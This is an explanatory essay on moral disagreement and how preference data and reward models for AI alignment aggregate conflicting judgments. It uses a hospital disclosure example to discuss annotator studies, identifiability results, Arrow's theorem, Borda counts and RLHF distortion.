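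Critics have questioned both the evidence and the explanation. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser replied in 2010 that the two regions differ only in how strongly they disapprove of violence after an insult, and that this is not a real moral disagreement. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) raises four objections to the idea that honour norms arose to deter attackers. Employers also had to fill in some facts that the letters left out. They may have disagreed about risk, with a southern employer believing that a man who killed under extreme provocation would be no danger at work and a northern employer fearing that he would be.

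Fraser and Hauser prefer an example from the Mexican state of Chiapas, where Linda Abarbanell and Hauser found that rural Mayan people did not judge a harmful action worse than a failure to act that caused the same harm. Urban Mayan people nearby and Western internet users judged the action worse. Doris and colleagues accept this as a compelling case of systematic moral difference.

If Nisbett and Cohen are right about herding, the disagreement about honour arose from different circumstances long ago. Herding has since almost disappeared from the South, and police are now widely available. By Broome's distinction, a southern employer's ancestors are a cause of his view, not a fact about the applicant, so this history does not make him and a northern critic both right by the same standard.

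### Faultless disagreement

Once Anna and Ben say which patients they mean, their disagreement disappears, because "tell the woman of sixty" and "do not tell the man of ninety" are compatible. That is a good result in their case, but it would be bad if every moral dispute disappeared this way. Suppose Jane says eating meat is wrong and Eric says it is permissible. On the simplest relativist view, Jane is reporting that she disapproves of eating meat and Eric that he does not. Both reports can be true, so Jane and Eric do not disagree. G. E. Moore objected in 1912 that a theory with this result must be mistaken, because they plainly do disagree.

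One reply is that Jane and Eric disagree in attitude. Jane wants people to stop eating meat and Eric does not, and events cannot satisfy both. Another reply draws on *faultless disagreement*, an idea explored by the philosophers Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane, in which two people disagree about the same claim although neither has made a mistake. On one version of this view, the claim "eating meat is wrong" has the same content whoever makes it, but whether it is true depends on the standards of the person assessing it. Jane and Eric disagree because she accepts the claim and he rejects it. The claim is true by Jane's standards and false by Eric's, but an onlooker can side with at most one of them, because they cannot both be right by the same standards.

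Anna and Ben therefore do not have a faultless disagreement in Kölbel and MacFarlane's sense, because they make different claims and are both right by the same standard. Two respondents who have the same patient in mind but apply different standards may have one. If the hospital treats Anna and Ben's disagreement as faultless, it may look for a compromise when it only needs to ask about the patient. If it treats a real conflict of standards as a misunderstanding, it will keep adding details to the question without resolving the disagreement.

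A related worry is that people who use different concepts of morality only talk past each other. Van Gorkum (2020) argues in *Meta-Ethical Pluralism and Disagreement* that different concepts leave more room for real disagreement than critics suppose. The hospital's case gives this some support, since two respondents may mean different things by "should" and still want the doctor to do incompatible things.

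### What annotators disagree about

Studies of annotators give some idea of how often missing context matters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two collections of preference data in which several annotators judged each pair of chatbot replies. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting disagreements where everyone expressed at most a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories. A disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages for the categories add up to more than 100.

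| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| The chatbot's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

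Some disagreements arise because a prompt can be read in more than one way. One user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply described what such a server does, and the other started to act like one. Both readings are reasonable, and annotators who read the prompt differently could choose different replies without disagreeing about what makes a reply good.

Missing context may explain more of the disagreement than this row shows. When the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one reply was 356 words long and another was 53. Zhang and colleagues treat a preference for either length as a matter of taste, but one annotator may have pictured someone in a shop who needed a quick answer, and another someone planning a present weeks ahead. The same goes for technical complexity, since the better explanation of Schrödinger's cat depends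 on how much physics the reader knows. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the prompts and replies, so asking the annotators what they had pictured could change the percentages.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements reflect individual preferences and not mistakes by annotators. Their evidence that annotator mistakes aren't the main cause is weaker than it looks, because none of their categories covers careless clicking. The "errors" row refers to mistakes in the chatbot's replies, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. The causes were also hard to classify. When three of the researchers separately classified 50 new examples from each dataset, their agreement was moderate, at 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

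Xu and Jurgens proposed a broader classification in January 2026, with three sources of disagreement:

- *Data factors* lie in the item itself, such as an ambiguous sentence or a short post without its surrounding conversation.
- *Task factors* lie in how developers ask the question. Unclear guidelines make answers less consistent, and finer rating scales produce more variation than a choice between two labels.
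- *Annotator factors* include people's moral values, personalities and backgrounds, as well as their lapses of attention.

Xu and Jurgens also separate systematic variation, which a model can learn to predict, from random variation. The hospital's problem involves more than one of their sources of disagreement. The question leaves out the patient, which is a fault in the data or the task, but which patient a respondent pictures probably depends on that respondent's experience. They note that the sources interact in this way, and that the same text can be clear for one task and ambiguous for another. They caution against inferring an individual's judgments from group identity, because it does not reliably predict them.

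If clashes of values caused most disagreements, people who disagree should have less similar values than people who agree. Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023), in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, tested this on Reddit. They used a language model to detect Schwartz's ten values in 11.4 million comments by 19,000 users, and built a profile of each user from how often each value came up. They then ran 100 tests, with different topics and settings, of whether pairs of users who had disagreed had less similar profiles than pairs who had agreed. Most tests favoured the hypothesis that profiles were equally similar in both kinds of pair. Only six gave evidence that disagreeing users had less similar values, and five of those concerned discussions of Black Lives Matter, where users' profiles varied most.

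This fits the idea that people with similar values often disagree for other reasons, including different contexts and factual beliefs. But how often someone mentions security is only a rough guide to how much they care about it. When van der Meer and colleagues replaced one profile in each pair with a person's own answers to a values questionnaire, most tests became inconclusive. Labelling values from text is also hard for people. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that a multi-party system would bring fresh ideas into politics, which one annotator linked to universalism and another to achievement and personal security.

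### Whether context can excuse anything

If different contexts can reconcile Anna's and Ben's views, it might seem that anyone could use context as an excuse. For example, a doctor who hides bad news because he dreads the conversation can always tell his critics that they do not know the patient.

But only a fact about the patient can excuse him, such as the patient having asked not to know, and the hospital can check that fact. He also has to accept what his excuse implies in other cases, even when it counts against him. Similarly, under Duncker's account of lending, a bank is justified in charging interest on a business loan, but a lender is wrong to profit from a starving family, because a loan made out of desperate need still has its biblical meaning.

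The objection has more force against people who explain disagreements after the fact. *The Humean Approach to Moral Diversity* defends the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that moral differences between societies arise from principles all humans share, and claims that sceptics have not found a single case that cannot be explained this way. That record is weak evidence if Hume's defenders choose each explanation after seeing the case.

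Exchanging contexts reduces this danger because Anna and Ben describe their patients before they know each other's answers. They can still add excuses later. Anna might refuse to speak to the old man's family first because she suspects that his daughters pressured him into asking for this. The hospital can add to the description that he made his request in private, to a doctor he trusted. If Anna changes her answer, the missing fact was the reason for her original one. If she raises a new suspicion each time the hospital rules out the last one, her suspicions are probably not why she wants to tell him.

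## What a record of choices cannot reveal

To exchange contexts, Anna and Ben have to describe the patients they pictured and answer a second time. Most preference data contains only first answers, and often doesn't show which ones came from the same person. With 100,000 respondents instead of 100, the hospital would know the split almost exactly, but it still would not know why people disagreed. Statisticians say a fact is not *identifiable* from a kind of data if no amount of that data would determine it.

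### What forced choices leave open

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) worked out exactly what is identifiable when anonymous annotators have to pick one of two options. They assume that each annotator has a stable type, which covers anything lasting about the person, such as values or a habitual way of reading the question. The type sets the probabilities that the annotator prefers the first option, prefers the second, or has no strict preference. Annotators with no strict preference may be indifferent, torn or unwilling to answer. In the model, they pick each option with equal probability if they have to choose.

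Score "tell the patient" as +1, "family first" as −1 and no strict preference as 0. Three numbers then describe a population:

- The average direction, μ, is the average score over everybody.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the disagreement that remains when each person answers the same question again. It equals the variance of people's own average scores, so it is 0 if everyone has the same average and 1 if half the people always say "tell" and half always say "family first".
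- The share with no strict preference is α.

The proportion who choose "tell" is (1 + μ)/2, so a 60–40 split means that μ is 0.2. The other two numbers only have to satisfy these limits:

α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The theorem states that every combination within the limits produces the same forced choices. For a 50–50 split, μ is 0, and the population could be any of these:

| Population | τ | α |
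| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone has a preference on each occasion, but it is as likely to go one way as the other | 0 | 0 |
| Half always prefer "tell" and half always prefer "family first" | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference, and everyone tosses a coin | 0 | 1 |

Developers could average away the variation in the first population, give different people different replies in the second, and ask a better question in the third. But they cannot tell from forced choices alone which population they have. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if two populations make the same forced choices, any test that uses only those choices will be wrong about one of them at least half the time.

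People with no preference may not choose as evenly as a fair coin would. Suppose 20 of the hospital's 100 respondents have no preference and all click "tell" because it comes first, while the other 80 split evenly. The hospital would again see 60 to 40, but now even the average lean toward "tell" would be misleading, because the respondents who have a preference are evenly divided.

### Asking the same person twice

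If the hospital picks two of its respondents at random, they will disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. Suppose it then asks everyone the same question again a few weeks later, and 8% contradict their first answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that persistent disagreement is twice the difference between these two rates:

τ = 2 × (0.48 − 0.08) = 0.8

If nobody had a stable view, people would contradict themselves as often as strangers disagree with each other, and τ would be 0. The table shows what other rates of self-contradiction would mean for a 60–40 split. The 25% row uses the inconsistency rate that Xu and Jurgens cite.

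| People who contradict themselves | Persistent disagreement (τ) | Largest possible share with no strict preference (α) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.96 | 0% |
| 8% | 0.80 | 16% |
| 25% | 0.46 | 50% |
| 48% | 0 | 80% |

The last column gives only an upper limit, because asking twice does not identify α. At 8%, there might be 52 people who always say "tell", 32 who always say "family first" and 16 who toss a coin each time. Or everyone might have a firm view, about 61 for telling and 39 for the family, and click the wrong answer about 4% of the time. To distinguish these cases, the hospital has to let people answer "no preference". Combining that option with asking twice identifies all three numbers.

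The method assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given that person's type. If respondents remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, disagreement will look more persistent than it is. Sampling error also makes τ imprecise. With 100 people, 8 contradictions could easily come from a true rate of 4%, which would put τ at 0.88, or 15%, which would put it at 0.66.

Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data. They simulated populations that called for different responses but produced matching forced choices. A rule that used only the forced choices did little better than guessing, while one that also used repeated questions and abstentions reliably chose the right response. This confirms the mathematics, but real annotators may not follow the model's assumptions as the simulated ones did.

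Even a perfect estimate of τ would not measure disagreement about values. Ben might picture the man of ninety every time he reads the question, and so answer "family first" every time. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that persistent disagreement can come from stable differences in how people interpret a task. The hospital could learn that Anna and Ben will keep disagreeing without learning that they share a standard.

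### Agreement for opposite reasons

If all 100 respondents chose to tell the patient, μ would be 1 and the limits would force τ and α to be 0, even if the respondents held contradictory beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) argue in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that such beliefs can be the reason people make the same choice. Their example is a duel between two gentlemen, either of whom can back down.

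Suppose each man values winning at 10, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −50, and each is 90% sure that he will win. Each expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 from fighting, so both prefer to fight. But their real chances of winning add up to 100%, and a man with these values should fight only if his chance is above 83%, which can be true of at most one of them. So at least one man would back down if he knew the real odds.

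Gilboa and colleagues use the duel to argue against the Pareto principle, according to which society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2016) objects more generally to applying the principle when people share a preference but have different reasons for it. Two of the hospital's respondents might both choose "tell", one because she thinks informed patients accept more treatment and live longer, and the other because he thinks they refuse treatment and die more peacefully. Good evidence about what patients do could turn one respondent against the policy.

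Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose one repair, which is to apply the Pareto principle only to choices that involve identical beliefs. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) still require unanimity, but they also require that at least one set of beliefs could justify everyone's preference if everyone shared it. The duel fails this test. They still accept trades based on different tastes, because "tastes cannot be wrong", whereas incompatible beliefs suggest that someone is mistaken.

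Identical beliefs are not always enough either. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that people may unanimously prefer something they would all reject after pooling their private information. Suppose a patient has one of three equally likely illnesses, A, B or C, and a treatment cures A and B but harms patients with C. One doctor has a test result that rules out A, and another has one that rules out B. Each now thinks the treatment has a 50% chance of working, and both recommend it. If they compared results, they would know the patient has C. A record of their recommendations, and even of the odds they gave, would show no disagreement.

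Unanimous choices may still justify a decision. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome calls the Pareto principle an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it links people's preferences to what is good for society. He thinks we should either link preferences to what ought to be done, as democracy does, or link what is good for individuals to what is good for society. On the democratic view, a unanimous vote could entitle the hospital to adopt its policy even if the vote doesn't show that the policy is good for patients.

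### Mistakes and motives

Choices also depend on how well people pursue what they want. A doctor who keeps putting off bad news behaves the same way whether he cares most about keeping patients calm and is good at it, or cares most about honesty but loses his nerve every time.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It describes a person by a reward function, which scores how far each action serves what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

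The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write the explanation down, and find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Applied to the doctor, they are:

- He wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- He wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, and always succeeds.
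- He wants to do the opposite of what he does at each moment, and always fails.

The believable explanation is longer because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that believable explanations are longer, and they assume a reasonable programming language. But they show more rigorously that reversing both the reward function and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original. So we cannot use simplicity to determine whether the doctor wants something or its opposite.

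They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Reward models already contain one such assumption, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats mistakes as more common when two options are close in value.

What people say is also behaviour, so interviewers need normative assumptions too, for instance that the doctor is sincere and knows his own mind. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation.

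### Priorities that concern the whole policy

Suppose a respondent called Clara wants the hospital to tell patients who speak little English as often as it tells everyone else. She would accept a policy of telling all patients, or one of always speaking to the family first, but not one of telling only fluent speakers. If the hospital asks her about a single patient, she can't answer from this priority alone, because the answer depends on what doctors do with other patients.

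Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call such priorities "inseparable". Their examples include proportionality, egalitarianism and equal treatment. They prove that the most strongly inseparable priorities cannot be detected from choices about single cases, even by an analyst told to look for them. Others show up in distorted form, which can make a person with a clear view of the whole policy seem inconsistent. Letting Clara abstain would not solve this, because the hospital would count her as having no strict preference when she has a strong one about the policy.

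Flanigan and Si also consider people whose own priorities conflict. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley will kill either a thousand strangers or the respondent's mother. Someone who wants both to save as many people as possible and to protect her family may have no settled answer. She might also have no answer if the choice were between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, because she cares about neither. If she is forced to choose, her answer shows neither the conflict nor the indifference. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when the report did not distinguish conflict from indifference.

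### Values and the features that accompany them

AI systems that learn from choices have to guess which feature of the chosen options mattered. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude either that the patient wants clear explanations or that they want family doctors.

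The researchers built a test from cases like this. They showed language models 5, 20 or 40 past choices by an invented user, in which a value always appeared with the same surface feature. For instance, the user always preferred an AI system that avoided harm and used formal language over one that was fair and used informal language. They then broke this pairing and asked the model whether the user would choose harm avoidance with informal language or fairness with formal language.

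Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta followed the underlying value in only 30% of about 105,000 trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Showing them more past choices made almost no difference. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

This shows that the models tended to favour surface features, but not that they were wrong about the users. The past choices fitted a user who cares about formality just as well as one who cares about avoiding harm. Most people would probably guess the second because they assume that harm matters more than tone, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting that a user will follow the value is not always reasonable, and that a perfect overlap between the value and the surface feature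 is a worst case. They did not train the models on the choices. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### What better questions can recover

Defenders of preference data can reply that many of these problems come from asking one question with two possible answers. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows how much a third option can add.

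Suppose the hospital offers three replies, with positions of +1 for "tell the patient", 0 for "ask the patient how much to say" and −1 for "family first". Each person scores a reply by multiplying its position by their own weight, then chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula or its extension to three options. Half the people in a divided population have a weight of 2 and the other half −2, while everyone in an indifferent population has a weight of 0.

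| Choice offered | Divided population | Indifferent population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell or ask | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Ask or family first | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Tell or family first | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| All three | 44% tell, 12% ask, 44% family first | 33% each |

Pairs cannot distinguish the two populations if each person answers only once, because the two halves of the divided population cancel out. With three options, the division becomes visible because few people on either side choose the middle reply. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 result from econometrics to show that three-way choices identify the whole distribution of weights, given enough people. Asking each person about many varied pairs would also work, but the number of pairs needed grows with the number of features that people care about.

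The result requires that scores be weighted sums of known features, that the replies vary enough, and that the replies people see not depend on their weights. The last condition could easily fail when annotators judge replies to prompts they wrote themselves. The practical gain was modest. In a test, simulated annotators had three personality types, two of which were exact opposites. Models trained on choices among three options predicted each opposite type's choices with 58% accuracy, compared with 52% and 55% for models trained on pairs. They did slightly worse on the third type.

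*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward, which takes account of how strongly each person feels. Standard training follows something closer to a Borda count, which ranks each option by its average share of wins. The paper also finds that even minimal information about annotators improves the result, and that full feedback from every type of user is enough to learn the best single policy.

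Choices can reveal beliefs too. Economists since Leonard Savage in the 1950s have inferred how likely people think an event is from the bets they accept. The method assumes that a prize is worth the same to someone however events turn out. This assumption can fail in a duel, where a bet that pays out on a man's own death is worth little to him, however likely he thinks he is to die.

### Writing the context into the options

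The hospital could also write the patient's circumstances into the question and still collect only choices.

Broome gives a theoretical basis for this in *Weighing Goods*. His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks turning down the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, but they aren't if staying at home after turning down a mountaineering trip is a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome.

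But if we can always split options this way, we can make anyone's choices look consistent. Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This limit seems right, but we can't tell from Maurice's choices whether cowardice is a good reason to treat the two evenings at home differently, so we have to judge that ourselves.

The number of possible cases is also a practical difficulty. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient give 1,024 possible patients, and twenty give more than a million. Edelman and colleagues similarly say that preference models cannot encode reasons "without impractically large state spaces". The hospital would not have to ask about every patient, since a model can generalise from some to others. But to satisfy Clara, it would have to offer whole policies as the options. With 1,024 kinds of patient and two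 possible actions for each, the number of policies has 309 digits. The hospital could show her a few, but it would need some idea of what she cares about to pick the right ones.

Choices among three options clearly count as preference data alone. Repeated questions and abstentions should count too, because nobody gives a reason or describes a circumstance. This holds even though the hospital has to know which answers came from the same person. So the defenders are right that preference data can separate lasting disagreement from noise and indifference, and critics who judge it by anonymous forced choices underrate it.

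When the options include context, the respondents still only choose, but whoever wrote the description had to know that a patient's request matters and that her hair colour does not. The hospital could test facts one at a time to see which ones change people's choices, but it would first have to think of them. If it never thinks to mention who usually deals with the doctors, Ben may go on assuming that the daughters do. The hospital could not learn why he keeps choosing the family from any number of further choices, but it could find out by asking him.

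## What happens when conflicting preferences are averaged

A hospital that needs a policy this month may not have time to ask Ben why he chose the family. It has to combine his answer with the other ninety-nine. It can count votes if there are only two options, but with three or more, the result can depend on the rule it uses to combine the answers.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose the hospital adds the option of asking patients how much they want to know, and the respondents split into three equal groups.

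| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Tell the patient | Ask the patient | Family first |
| 2 | Ask the patient | Family first | Tell the patient |
| 3 | Family first | Tell the patient | Ask the patient |

The third group puts asking last because they think the question reveals the bad news. Two-thirds of respondents prefer telling over asking, two-thirds prefer asking over speaking to the family first, and two-thirds prefer speaking to the family first over telling. Whichever policy the hospital adopts, a majority would rather have a different one. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

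Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a cleverer rule cannot solve the problem. In its usual modern form, his theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. No such rule meets all three of these conditions:

- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- *Independence*: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
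- *No dictator*: there is no person whose preferences always become the collective ranking.

The theorem requires the rule to work for every possible set of rankings, but some sets are easier to aggregate than others. For example, cycles cannot arise when preferences are single-peaked.

Amartya Sen argued that rankings contain too little information for a good social choice. They don't show how strongly anyone feels, or who is badly off. In his 1998 Nobel lecture, he imagined people dividing a cake by majority vote, each wanting as much as possible. With three people, two can always vote to take part of the third's share, even if the third is the poorest. The rankings would be the same whether that person was rich or poor.

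Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if we measure how strongly each person feels but cannot compare one person's gains with another's. If we can compare them, other rules become possible, such as choosing the option with the highest average welfare or the one that is best for whoever is worst off.

### The reward model as a voting rule

Developers who train a reward model on pooled comparisons are also combining rankings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the resulting scores rank replies by Borda count, or average share of wins. An and Du (2026) point out in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, that this happens even when developers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

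The Borda count can disagree with majority voting. Suppose the hospital's third option is to tell nobody. For sixty respondents, the first choice is to tell the patient, the second is to tell the family and the last is to tell nobody. For the other forty, the first choice is to tell the family, the second is to tell nobody and the last is to tell the patient.

| Option | Votes against "tell the patient" | Votes against "family first" | Votes against "tell nobody" | Borda count |
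| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the patient | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Family first | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Tell nobody | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Telling the patient beats each of the other options by 60 to 40, but "family first" has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to telling nobody. If the hospital dropped "tell nobody", which is no one's first choice, telling the patient would win. The Borda count therefore breaks Arrow's independence condition.

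A reward model produces the same order because training adjusts the scores until each reply's total predicted wins equal its actual wins. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a reply with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the reply with the most actual wins must end up with the highest score.

If the hospital collects equally many votes on each pair, the fitted scores are 0.31 for "family first", 0 for "tell the patient" and −1.24 for "tell nobody". They lead to these predictions:

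| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Tell the patient" over "family first" | 60% | 42% |
| "Tell the patient" over "tell nobody" | 60% | 78% |
| "Family first" over "tell nobody" | 100% | 82% |

No set of three scores can match all three results, and the set that fits best reverses the answer to the main question. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to recommend speaking to the family first.

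This can happen even when majority votes and average values rank the options the same way. Suppose the sixty assign a value of 3 to telling the patient, 1 to telling the family and 0 to telling nobody, while the forty assign 0, 1 and 0.5 to the same options. The averages are then 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2, which give the same order as the majority votes. The reward model still ranks telling the family first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

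They also point out that the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the sixty falsely ranked telling nobody above speaking to the family first, the Borda count of "family first" would fall to 40%, and telling the patient would win with 60%.

The result also depends on which replies developers choose to compare. If they draw both replies in each comparison at random, "family first" wins when "tell nobody" makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and telling the patient wins when "tell nobody" makes up less. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. They estimated how much different political groups valued each answer, and found that changing how often the answers were compared could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

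### The student-aid case

To illustrate the problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they prefer information about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families, or other content. Most users come from high-income families and choose the other content, so the chatbot learns in training to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly, but may leave low-income students without information they need to afford college.

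Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and gain 1 from the other content and nothing from the aid information. The remaining 20% gain 10 from the aid information and nothing from the other content. The average gains are:

- Other content: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- Aid information: 0.2 × 10 = 2

The aid information is worth two and a half times as much on average, but loses the vote 80 to 20. The result would be the same if the low-income students gained 100 from it or only 0.1, because votes record which option each student prefers but not by how much. Sen made this point about rankings, and it is also why anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023.

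If users gave numerical ratings instead, ordinary regression would recover the average. But two people may mean different things by a rating of 7, and users who want their favourite to win have a reason to exaggerate. Giving extreme feelings little weight can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that a system catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

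### Estimating a distribution of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. One version of the reward model outputs an average and a variance, and another outputs a probability for each of several fixed scores. The predicted chance that someone prefers reply A to reply B is the chance that a score drawn from A's range is higher than one drawn from B's. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge the reply.

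They tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Pooling the two halves turns the annotators' instructions into hidden context. They then gave the reward models pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful reply above the safe one. For harmless prompts, they measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which reply was more helpful.

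| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

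The cautious versions judge each reply by a score near the bottom of its range, which penalizes replies that are very helpful by one standard and very harmful by another. The method also detected the pooling without information about the instructions. In the average-and-variance version, the visible text accounted for 53% of the variation in scores for the pooled data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness half alone and 77% for the harmlessness half alone.

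The benefit came from the caution, since without it both new versions chose harmful replies more often than the standard model did. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train chatbots with them. Caution makes sense when one of the standards is safety, but it would not help the low-income students, because some users gain nothing from the aid information and others gain nothing from the other content, so both kinds of content have the same lowest score.

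A more recent method, *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026), estimates how much the strength of people's preferences varies. It raised overall performance by 11.2 points on one of the two small language models tested, and the gains were largest on data with more varied preferences. But the method assumes that everyone leans towards the higher-scoring reply, some more strongly than others. It would therefore treat the hospital's forty as weakly preferring to tell the patient, even if they firmly oppose it.

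### How far training can fall short

In the student-aid example, every user always picks the option that is better for them. Real people waver when they care little about a choice, so their inconsistency partly shows how strongly they feel. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much this information helps. They assume that each person values every option between 0 and 1, and chooses between two options by the Bradley–Terry formula after multiplying the values by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people pick the option they value more.

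Let β be 5, and shrink the students' gains from 10 and 1 to 1 and 0.1. Low-income users now choose the aid information 99.3% of the time, while high-income users choose the other content only 62% of the time. The aid information's total share is:

0.2 × 99.3% + 0.8 × 38% ≈ 50%

So the vote is tied, although the aid information is worth two and a half times as much on average. If the chatbot could offer many other kinds of content, all tied with each other, anonymous data with one comparison per user could not show which kinds were worth more.

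Gölz and colleagues define a method's *distortion* as the highest average value anyone could have achieved, divided by the average value the method does achieve, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of what they could have had. With one comparison per user and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

For the Borda count, the best guarantee they prove is the square of this number.

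| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Proven upper limit for the Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who almost never wavers reveals little about how much they care.

RLHF can do worse than the Borda column suggests because developers also keep the trained chatbot close to its original version. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The scores cannot match every comparison, so training fits common comparisons more closely than rare ones. If the chatbot mostly has to choose between replies that annotators rarely compared, it relies on the least accurate scores.

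Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that does not use scores, looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat in a vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the values in the third column of the table. In the example with "tell nobody", this method would choose telling the patient. But in the cycle with three equal groups, it would pick each policy a third of the time, and few hospitals would want to choose at random what to tell dying patients.

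All these results describe worst cases, so ordinary training may do much better on real populations. The paper also leaves open how large RLHF's distortion can be when annotators compare replies drawn from the original chatbot.

### One policy for different users

Shirali and colleagues explain why giving different users different answers, as one might in the student-aid case, is not always possible or desirable. The user's type may be unknown, and on matters of truth or safety a common answer may matter more than individual tastes. They argue that a single policy should be optimized for the average of the scores that different types of user would give.

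Part of their argument is mathematical. A person's choices depend only on the gaps between the scores they give to replies, so adding 5 to every score from one group would not change any of its choices. But it could change which group appears worst off, so a rule that favours the worst-off group could give different answers for the same data. The average doesn't have this problem, because the addition raises every reply's average by the same amount and leaves the order of the replies unchanged.

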